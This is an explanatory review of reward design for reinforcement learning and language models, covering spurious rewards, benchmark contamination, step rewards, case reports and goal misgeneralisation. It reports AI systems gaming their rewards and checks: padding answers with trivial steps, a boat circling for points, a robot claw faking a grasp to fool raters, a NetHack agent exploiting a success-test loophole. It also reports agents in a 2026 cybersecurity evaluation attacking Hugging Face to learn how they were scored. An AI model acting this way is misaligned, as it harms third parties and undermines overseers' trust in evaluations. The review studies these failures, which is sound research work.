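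Random and wrong rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo, a family of models with open training data, and sometimes made them worse. Someone who tested a new reward only on Qwen could therefore credit it with a gain that random rewards would also have produced. Shao and colleagues found that two recently published training methods worked consistently on Qwen but often did not improve the others.

Training measurably changed how Qwen2.5-Math-7B reasoned. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. It was right in 60.9% of answers with code and 28.0% of those without. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Under random rewards, the share of answers with code gradually rose to 95.6%. On average, problems where the model switched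 from words to code accounted for 58.3% of its improvement.

Shao and colleagues tested whether code caused the improvement by making the untrained model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python. Its accuracy rose to 64.4%. The same statement lowered the accuracy of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%, because that model reasons better in words.

The researchers also withheld the reward from any answer that contained code. The reward for using the box then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for wrong answers still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. The use of code therefore explains only part of the effect. When the model was rewarded for correct answers, it used code more at first, then less as its reasoning in words improved, which suggests that this training taught it something beyond using code.

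### Clipping, contamination or a strong model

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so random rewards should encourage and discourage answers equally on average. Shao and colleagues think training still moves in a consistent direction because of clipping, which limits how far each update can move a token's probability. With a margin of 20%, a token with probability 0.05 reaches the upper limit at 0.06, while a token with probability 0.9 never reaches it because the limit would be 1.08. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, and training drifts towards what the model already tends to do. Without clipping, performance in their runs improved or declined by chance.

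In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite with the same model. Their unclipped runs often improved, and some clipped runs got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This difference in size isn't decisive, because under random rewards the larger signal is noise that partly cancels over many steps, whereas a small bias in a constant direction would add up. They used no KL penalty, so that cannot be what pulled the model towards its existing behaviour.

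A second explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of problems and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%.

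Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding every wrong answer quickly damaged the model. They also found that the official chat template, a fixed wrapper around each question, lowered the untrained Qwen model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training on MATH-500 only restored the score the model could reach without the template.

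Shao and colleagues' own results agree with this. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data was collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Chen and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that random rewards help models already strong on the task. They report that, in a run without clipping, a Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before the run became unstable. A smaller Qwen-Math model, which may also have seen the test, did not gain as much. But the Llama result does not rule out contamination, since Chen and colleagues note that both the Llama base model and the stronger model show signs of it on MATH-500.

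Their mathematical argument is also incomplete, because it helps explain why training is steadier for a strong model but not why the model improves. In a group of G answers with n correct, they calculate how much advantage the correct answers lose when the rewards are random instead of accurate. The average loss is n(G − n)/G, which for 16 answers is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model loses less. But accurate rewards would have given the correct answers a total advantage of exactly n(G − n)/G, so on average random rewards leave them with none.

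*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same contrast as *Spurious Rewards* with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, which improved when trained on incorrect rewards while Llama and OLMo did not. It attributes the improvement to contamination, although Qwen3-8B showed weaker signs of memorised answers than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, leaves open which of the three explanations is right, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". In all three explanations, the gain comes from something the model had before reinforcement learning began.

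### Whether correct rewards add new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even correct rewards mainly bring out what the starting (base) model can already do. They measure this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

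Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45% because the model solves A much more reliably, but average pass@128 falls from about 96% to 50% because it can no longer solve B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Trained models did better on a single attempt, but base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 points when both had 128 attempts. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, but training on a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

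With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base and trained models each answered 25 of these correctly. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 and the trained model for 23, so luck can't explain the result there.

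The policy-gradient formula from an earlier section gives one reason to expect sharpening, because answers that the base model rarely gives have little effect on training.

Whether an ability counts as new also depends on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10, the ability would probably look new in a test with 128 attempts, but a test with 100,000 would show that the base model could already solve the problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts even random typing would produce a correct solution. A user who can't tell which of 128 answers is right still gains a lot from a model that is usually right the first time.

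Other researchers report that reinforcement learning does create new abilities. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, cite two examples. The ProRL method improved performance on artificial reasoning tasks where base models did badly. Yuan and co-workers found that trained models applied functions in combinations that were new to them and that the base model could not handle.

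### Controlling the pretraining data as well

The two sides are hard to compare because few people outside the companies know what data commercial models were pretrained on. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO to problems of a chosen difficulty, and counted a test answer as correct only if every step was also right.

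On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which is the sharpening that Yue and colleagues describe. However, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had seen, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on test problems of that length and on those with 15 to 20 operations. The base model had almost never solved the longest problems in 128 attempts, and they appeared in neither stage of training, so the model must have learned to combine familiar operations into longer chains. The gains disappeared when the training problems were already familiar or much too hard.

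In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the reinforcement learning fixed and varied the pretraining. The pretraining data contained problems of every length set in one kind of story, and different amounts of only the simplest problems set in a second kind. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally. When the second kind made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, the models did not learn to solve longer problems of that kind. When it made up 1%, they learned to solve even those with 20 operations. Pretraining had to supply the basic elements, but not examples of how to combine them in the second kind of story.

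Zhang and colleagues conclude that both sides of the dispute are right about different tasks. Pretraining covers ordinary mathematics and programming well, so reinforcement learning has little to add, whereas the studies that found new abilities used artificial tasks that pretraining hardly covers. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on very small models and one family of artificial problems, and it leaves open how much of what people want from large models lies just beyond their pretraining.

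They also tested mid-training, a stage of supervised practice between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the longest problems. Using a large share of the computation for mid-training and a little for reinforcement learning gave the highest pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while a larger share for reinforcement learning worked better on the longest problems.

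*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) separates the effect of what a model is trained on from the effect of when it is trained on it. Every version draws on the same 796,175 worked examples of logic puzzles, either in a separate mid-training stage or mixed into pretraining or reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) supports the view that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. The disagreement is now more about which tasks and training problems allow this than about whether it is possible.

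### Rewards for intermediate steps

A single reward at the end of an answer that may run to thousands of tokens gives little indication of which part was good. Designers therefore often add rewards for intermediate steps. Zhang and colleagues used

R = α × (1 if the final answer is correct) + (1 − α) × (share of required steps that are correct)

With α = 0.2, most of the reward came from the steps. Compared with rewarding only the final answer, adding step rewards raised pass@1 on the longest problems by 4 to 5 points and reduced the number of correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

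A stricter version, which gave the reward only if the answer and every step were correct, also improved performance. This reward is even sparser than one for the final answer alone, so at least some of the benefit seems to come from a better definition of success rather than more frequent feedback.

Zhang and colleagues could check each step because they had generated the problems and knew every intermediate result. More often, a second neural network scores each step, and the model's reward is the sum of the scores for all the steps it writes. Gao and co-workers reported in 2024 that models trained this way padded their answers with trivial steps, which increased their reward.

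If each acceptable step earns 0.9 and a correct final answer earns 1, a correct solution in five steps earns 5.5, while a wrong answer with five reasonable steps and ten trivial ones earns 13.5. A language model can't return to an earlier state, because its text only grows, but it can collect extra reward by padding, much as an agent learning to ride a bicycle can by riding in circles. Padding would not have worked with Zhang and colleagues' reward, which divides by the number of required steps and gives nothing for extra ones.

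Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes, clipping and differencing. Clipping here limits rewards, unlike the clipping in PPO and GRPO, which applies to probabilities. One simple form subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.4 gets −0.5. Extra steps can then never raise the total reward, but they can lower it, so a model may learn to leave out a useful step that the scoring network tends to rate low.

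Differencing rewards each step for the change in score rather than the score itself. Whether this is potential-based shaping depends on the order of subtraction. Suppose three steps score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If each step earns its own score minus the previous one, starting from 0, the rewards are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. Resetting the score to 0 when the answer ends adds a final reward of −0.9, which brings the total to 0. This is undiscounted potential-based shaping, with the score of the solution so far as the potential, so it leaves the best policy unchanged.

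If each step instead earns its own score minus the next one, and the last step keeps its full score, the rewards are −0.2, −0.2 and 0.9. The rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's score, so the total is 0.5, the score of the first step. Padding still can't accumulate reward, but the total now depends on what the model writes, so the invariance theorem doesn't apply. A step that merely looks good to the scoring network could earn a higher total than one that more often leads to the right answer.

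### Rewards for format and length

A format reward encourages the model to present its answer in a way that the checking program can read, such as inside a box. The model can collect this reward only once per answer, and a correct answer in a box also earns the reward for correctness. But on problems that the model can't yet solve, GRPO can make even a small format reward strongly affect training. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are wrong and 8 of them use the box. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, those 8 answers get a score of +1 and the others get −1, whether the format reward is 0.1 or 1.

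The format reward in Shao and colleagues' table raised the score by 13.8 points, even though it ignored whether answers were right. A run with only a format reward is therefore a useful comparison when measuring progress from any reward that also requires a particular format.

Answer length can affect training even when the designer has not set a reward for it. The version of GRPO that Wu and colleagues use divides the training signal for each answer by the answer's length. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer therefore receives a tenth of the penalty that a token in a 100-token wrong answer receives, which weakens the pressure against long wrong answers.

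A designer who wants shorter answers can subtract a small penalty from the reward for every token, but this changes which answers earn the most reward. At 0.0005 per token, using 1,000 tokens to check a result lowers the reward by 0.5. If a correct answer earns 1, checking increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 50 percentage points. A model trained with this penalty could learn to stop checking its results, a habit that helped Llama at Countdown.

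### Dense rewards recovered from demonstrations

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) obtain a reward for every token without a separate scoring network. They fine-tune a language model to imitate 100,000 sample answers, then use its learned probabilities as a reward. They justify this by arguing that such imitation is mathematically equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour.

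A language model computes a number for each possible next token and turns these numbers into probabilities with a softmax. If we read the numbers as Q-values, and define V(s) as the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, then

log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Without discounting, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), where r is the inferred reward and s′ is the text with the new token added. Substituting gives

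log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The log-probability is therefore the inferred reward plus a potential-based shaping term, with V as the potential. In theory, training on the log-probability gives the same best policies as training on the inferred reward.

Log-probabilities are never positive, so adding them up favours short answers. To counter this, Li and colleagues subtract from each token's log-probability the one that the same model gave it halfway through fine-tuning. A token then earns a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely. In one example, they changed a correct calculation of overtime pay so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward.

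They trained four models with this method and with several variants. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark with those of the model fine-tuned by imitation alone. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer. Ties count as half, so 50 means no improvement.

| Model | Full method | Total reward paid at the end | Shaping term removed | Halfway model not subtracted |
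|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 57.9 | 58.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 | 55.9 | 55.0 | 46.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0 | 46.6 | 53.9 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 | 65.6 | 63.5 | 50.6 |

Giving the total reward at the end changes only its timing. With a basic policy-gradient method, the average gradient stays the same but individual estimates are noisier. The gap between the first two columns therefore probably reflects how well the models learned, not a difference in which behaviour received the most reward. The gap was small for three of the models and large for Mistral.

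Removing the shaping term, so that training uses r instead of the log-probability, lowered the win rate by 1.8 to 8.9 points across three benchmarks and all four models. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to noise in V. The softmax's behaviour supports this explanation, because adding the same amount to every token's logit changes V but not the probabilities. Imitation therefore doesn't determine V, and calculating r from V can add an arbitrary amount at each step.

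However, the formula that Li and colleagues give for this variant doesn't subtract the halfway model either. If the runs followed the formula, they removed both the shaping and the subtraction, and the fair comparison is with the last column, which uses the log-probability alone. The variant without shaping was 8 to 14 points better than the last column across the three benchmarks. The ablation would then favour removing the potential term, contrary to the paper's conclusion. Training on r with the halfway model's own r subtracted would settle which reading is right.

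The method also makes it hard to separate the effects of the starting policy and the shaping reward. Reinforcement learning begins from the fine-tuned model, and the reward comes from that same model and an earlier copy of it. The demonstrations would therefore still influence training if researchers removed only the reward or changed only the starting weights. To measure each contribution, researchers could use half of the demonstrations for the starting policy and the other half for the reward, then compare the result with runs that use each half alone.

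## Case reports and surveys of how rewards are designed in practice

Many of the best-known examples of failed reward design come from case reports, in which researchers training an agent for some other purpose noticed it behaving oddly and worked out why. Surveys of published reward functions and studies of the people who write them give a better idea of how common the underlying mistakes are.

### A boat race with no need to finish

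OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for finishing. The researchers used the score as the agent's reward because they assumed a high score would go with finishing the race.

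The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than is possible by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, as in the case of the circling bicycle. In OpenAI's account, the points were the game's score, and the agent had no separate reward for finishing. The difference affects whether potential-based shaping would have helped. Such shaping preserves whichever policy is best under the task reward, so it could have made finishing the best policy again only if finishing had earned a reward of its own.

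OpenAI suggested imitating human players instead of specifying a reward, since nearly all of them try to finish the race, but did not report trying this. Using imitation only to set the starting policy would probably be a weaker remedy, because the boat would begin by racing properly but would still earn more reward in the lagoon if it found it during further training.

### Four accounts of an added or substitute reward

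In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues present 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised the people working on them. The designers responded in different ways and did not always change the reward.

In a set of battles based on StarCraft II, each agent controlled one army unit and earned a reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. The shields of one race, the Protoss, grow back, so the agents learned to leave these enemies alive, let their shields recover and attack again. Suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and a shield of 50. Killing it earns 150 once, while wearing down its shield four times earns 200 and leaves the enemy alive to be attacked again. Subtracting reward whenever a shield recovers would remove the gain from this cycle, just as potential-based shaping subtracts reward when an agent leaves a good state.

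The designers patched this exploit, though it is unclear from the account whether they changed the reward or the game. Agents in the same project also learned to run out of the area where they had control, and StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle for them. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls seeing this in runs without reward shaping, so removing the damage reward would not have prevented it. The designers changed the rules at the boundary instead.

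Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for each screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. This helped the agent leave the first room, but it then stayed in an area where animated water, flowers and people walking about kept changing the picture. When Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, the agent began to explore the rest of the map. He describes changing only that setting, so this is close to a controlled comparison, although he does not say how many runs he did.

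A simulated robot claw had to grasp objects, and its reward came from people's choices of the better clip in pairs of short clips. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers kept this method and added visual cues that made depth easier to judge, which they say solved the problem.

In a NetHack task, an agent had to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon. Martin Klissarov and co-workers gave it an added reward based on a language model's judgements of what looked like progress. The agent succeeded in an unprecedented 40% of attempts, but without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate, so the other monsters changed their appearance at random. When one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the program recorded a success.

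The flaw here was in the test for success, not in the added reward. The researchers suspect that the added reward made the agent better at exploring, so it found a loophole earlier agents had missed. Pan and colleagues' experiments with larger networks likewise showed that a more capable agent can expose a fault in a reward that looked adequate. The NetHack account doesn't report a corrected test or a new run.

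### What a case report can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen, and often to explain how. For example, we can see from the scores alone why a boat would circle the lagoon. It is much harder to tell from one case how often such failures happen, or whether the same agent would have behaved well with a different reward or starting policy.

Dharna and colleagues gathered new accounts by asking researchers for stories in which AI surprised its creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe. Sixteen of the 26 accounts are new, and the others come from the public record. The number of accounts does not indicate the rate of failure, because a shaping reward that worked as planned would not have qualified, and an agent that learned nothing would probably not have seemed worth submitting.

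Few of the accounts include a comparison run. Dharna and colleagues think the boat probably would not have learned to circle on a track without a lagoon, which is plausible, but they don't report a test. The Minecraft account is a partial exception, because agents that started from the general policy exploited a glitch that rewarded them for items they had not made, while those with the early-game start did not.

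The lack of comparisons also limits what we can learn from a much more serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the evaluation scored them.

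The investigation can't establish whether reinforcement learning taught these agents to care about scores, though such training may well have done so. METR's staff studied messages and transcripts from the evaluation, and their remit did not cover earlier incidents during training. They also had no matching model with a different training reward or starting point to compare. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had mostly been given accidentally impossible tasks. Their behaviour could have come from pretraining, rewards in later training, their situation, or some combination of these.

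### Rewards for self-driving cars

A survey can examine a defined set of rewards, whether or not anything went wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they usually wrote to the researchers for the missing information.

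They judged that 13 of the 19 used reward shaping, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. Such habits are usually good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers studied in detail. None of the eight separated the shaping reward from the true reward or discussed policy invariance, and only two acknowledged using shaping.

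Knox and colleagues then tested the rewards directly, without training any agents. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine rewards for which they could calculate both returns, seven gave the car that crashes the higher return.

Suppose a reward function gives 10 points per kilometre and subtracts 40 for a collision. A car that crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip scores 50 − 40 = 10, while a parked car scores 0. Raising the penalty to 100 makes parking the better option, because the crash now scores −50. But the reward function still favours very dangerous driving over parking, since any car that averages more than 10 kilometres between crashes scores above 0.

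Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for all nine rewards and compared it with accident rates in the United States. Even the strictest reward favoured driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, but neither point narrows the gap much.

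These tests show how a reward ranks outcomes, but they don't show how a trained car will drive. A car that can reach its destination safely earns more by doing so than by crashing or staying parked, so the wrong ranking may never affect its behaviour. The ranking matters when the car can't yet drive safely, because the reward still favours setting off over staying parked. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published driving policies, and suggest that designers had probably noticed any such loopholes and adjusted the reward. One paper reported a milder problem, in which the reward encouraged cars to keep to the centre of the track, so they missed the best racing line.

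Knox and colleagues recommend using pre-initialisation or explicit, temporary shaping to make learning possible, so that designers don't have to set penalties in the true reward too low. If a realistic penalty for crashing would teach an untrained agent never to move, they argue, a good enough starting policy could avoid this, and so could a penalty that starts small and rises to its true value during training.

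*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers driving, found no other comprehensive method for validating rewards. It describes these checks as hard to do by hand in settings as complicated as traffic.

### Experts tuning rewards by trial and error

All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched what it did, adjusted the reward and tried again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. They then studied the effects of trial-and-error design in a small grid world.

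The agent in this world has 200 steps, and its true score is the number of steps on which it is fed. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The designer chooses four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues trained agents on thousands of such rewards, ranked the rewards by the true score, and then changed one part of the training. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. In the table, A2C is a policy-gradient method and DDQN is a variant of DQN.

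| Settings compared | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |

A reward that worked well in one setting therefore often didn't work well in another. This is partly because changing the discount factor can change which policy is best under a given reward. Changing the learning rate doesn't change the best policy, so this can't explain the low correlation between learning rates. Chance also lowers these correlations, since each score is an average of only ten agents, but the differences remained when Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times. One reward produced a total of roughly 87,000 to 102,000 fed steps over training at a discount factor of 0.8, but only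 5,000 to 20,000 at 0.99.

They also watched 30 people design a reward for this task in an hour-long session. The participants counted as experts because they had used or studied reinforcement learning. Most were doctoral students. Every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone, yet 97% of the participants shaped the reward. Just over half (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water.

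This usually happened because people scored each situation by how good it seemed and didn't consider how the rewards would add up. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty and 1 for fed and not thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking. An agent that does this earns 0.3 on most steps, while one that goes to eat will eventually get thirsty and may have to walk nine steps back at −1 each.

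Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. They counted a participant as overfitting if a reward the participant had tried and rejected did better than the final one under at least one of three standard algorithms. For example, one participant rejected a reward that kept a DDQN agent fed for about 28 steps per episode and chose one that kept it fed for 0.2. The 68% is a loose estimate because the threshold for "better" was only four extra fed steps per episode, and the test did not include the participant's own algorithm and settings. Some of the final rewards may have been poor choices for any algorithm.

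Overfitting can also make an ablation misleading, because a reward tuned for the complete system may not suit the system without one of its components. Booth and colleagues make this point about learning algorithms. It probably applies to starting policies too, although they didn't vary those.

### When a language model does the tuning

Language models can now do much of this trial and error, as in the MiniGrid tests described earlier. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six systems that do this, and the quality of their rewards again varied widely. In one round, eight rewards for the same button-pressing task led to success rates between 0% and 89%. The researchers also tested 30 design choices, such as how to summarise results for the model, and only four clearly helped.

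Some of these systems change the starting policy along with the reward. For example, when RDA trains on a revised reward, it starts from a policy it has already trained, so the final reward alone may not explain the final agent's behaviour.

Two of the researchers rated recordings of the trained agents to see whether high scores meant good behaviour. Among 67 policies for simulated humanoid robots, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned about as much, so the benchmark's rewards for walking and crawling are themselves flawed.

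An odd gait may not matter if the robot only needs to arrive. A simulated care robot failed more seriously. It scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

In this small study, two people involved in the research rated whether robots had completed their tasks. Their ratings agreed well with the benchmark scores for robot arms (correlation 0.78) but poorly for humanoids (0.26). Part of the disagreement may come from the raters, because people can't judge speed or contact force accurately from a video. The researchers expect vision-language models that judge robots from images to have the same difficulty, and recommend giving them the measurements as well.

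## Tests of what trained agents pursue

When the exit sign always hangs over the door, as in the first section's example, the door robot earns as much by following the sign as by heading for the door. Adding a few offices with the sign on the wrong wall would make heading for the door earn more, but the difference may be too small to change what the robot learns. Suppose the sign is on the wrong wall in 1% of training offices and each success earns 1. A robot that always follows the sign then averages at most 0.01 less than the best possible policy. Few training runs get that close to the optimum, and a designer who sees 98% success may well attribute the failures to awkwardly placed furniture.

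Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale returns between 0 and 1 and call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal there can reduce reward. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the shortfall from optimal return that training allows, some policy that counts as near-optimal pursues the wrong goal on every level. They prove only that such a policy exists, and whether training finds it depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

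Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels. It looks for levels with high regret, where the policy falls far short of the best possible return, so a sign-following robot would keep meeting misplaced signs until it stopped following them. An ideal version of this method provably prevents the problem. Existing versions did better than random sampling in small grid worlds but sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal. The method also needs a simulator that can create levels exposing a wrong goal, and a reward that is correct in those levels. Potential-based shaping would not affect the method because it leaves regret unchanged, but a bonus that an agent can collect in a loop would distort regret.

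### Moving the coin

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, so the reward was correct. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the hazards but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

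An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation shows goal misgeneralisation, which differs from simply failing to cope. Langosco and colleagues make the difference precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent is heading for some goal and one in which it follows a rule with no goal. In a small grid world, they moved the goal, and one agent went competently to the goal's old position. Its path was about 8 million times more probable under the goal-directed explanation. For an agent that got stuck after starting from an unfamiliar square, the explanation without a goal was slightly better. The calculation has to cover every candidate goal, so it is impractical in large environments.

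An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin, and their agents got the coin only slightly more often than that. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. Without the baseline, the 59.13% would look like evidence that the standard agent was pursuing the coin. The difference between the two agents could come from avoiding monsters and lava.

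When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents ignored it much less often in the test, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that even limited variety could be enough, since agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere. In mazes, agents needed more variation. They kept using the top right corner as a guide to the cheese until its position in training varied over quite a large region.

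In Keys and Chests, another of the games, an agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and collecting keys had never earned a reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was an easier goal to learn because agents come across keys more often than they earn rewards. If a designer had added a bonus for keys, the bonus would have seemed to cause this behaviour, so a test of shaping needs an agent trained without shaping for comparison.

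A single agent's policy and critic can learn different wrong goals. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible, and the highest values to positions just before the final wall. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, leaving the positions with the highest values. A designer who used this critic as a potential, as in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, would reward the agent for approaching the wall.

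### Reading and steering the maze agents

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of the maze agents. During training, the cheese had always been in the top right 5-by-5 area. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top right corner.

In about 5,000 mazes where the agent reached a junction with the cheese one way and the corner the other, it went to the cheese 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese helped predict its choice even after the model accounted for the number of steps, as if seeing the cheese nearby triggered the pursuit of it. The agent therefore has at least two goals, and the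 maze affects which one it follows, so "it wants the corner" is a poor summary of its behaviour.

To find where the network represents the cheese, Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through, which has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. In 11 channels, activity peaked at the cheese's position. To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in another maze. The swap changed the most likely move at the junction in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels mainly carry the cheese's position, with some influence from other features of the maze.

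By setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, they could also often make the agent ignore the real cheese and walk to the matching part of the maze. This worked best near the agent's usual route to the top right corner. Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, which suggests that other parts of the network also encode its location.

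These methods could help compare shaped and unshaped agents. Two agents might both go to the corner, one because it never learned to track the cheese and the other because it tracks the cheese but usually gives the corner more weight. They might behave the same way in most tests, but correcting them would probably take different amounts of further training.

### A villager in place of a tree

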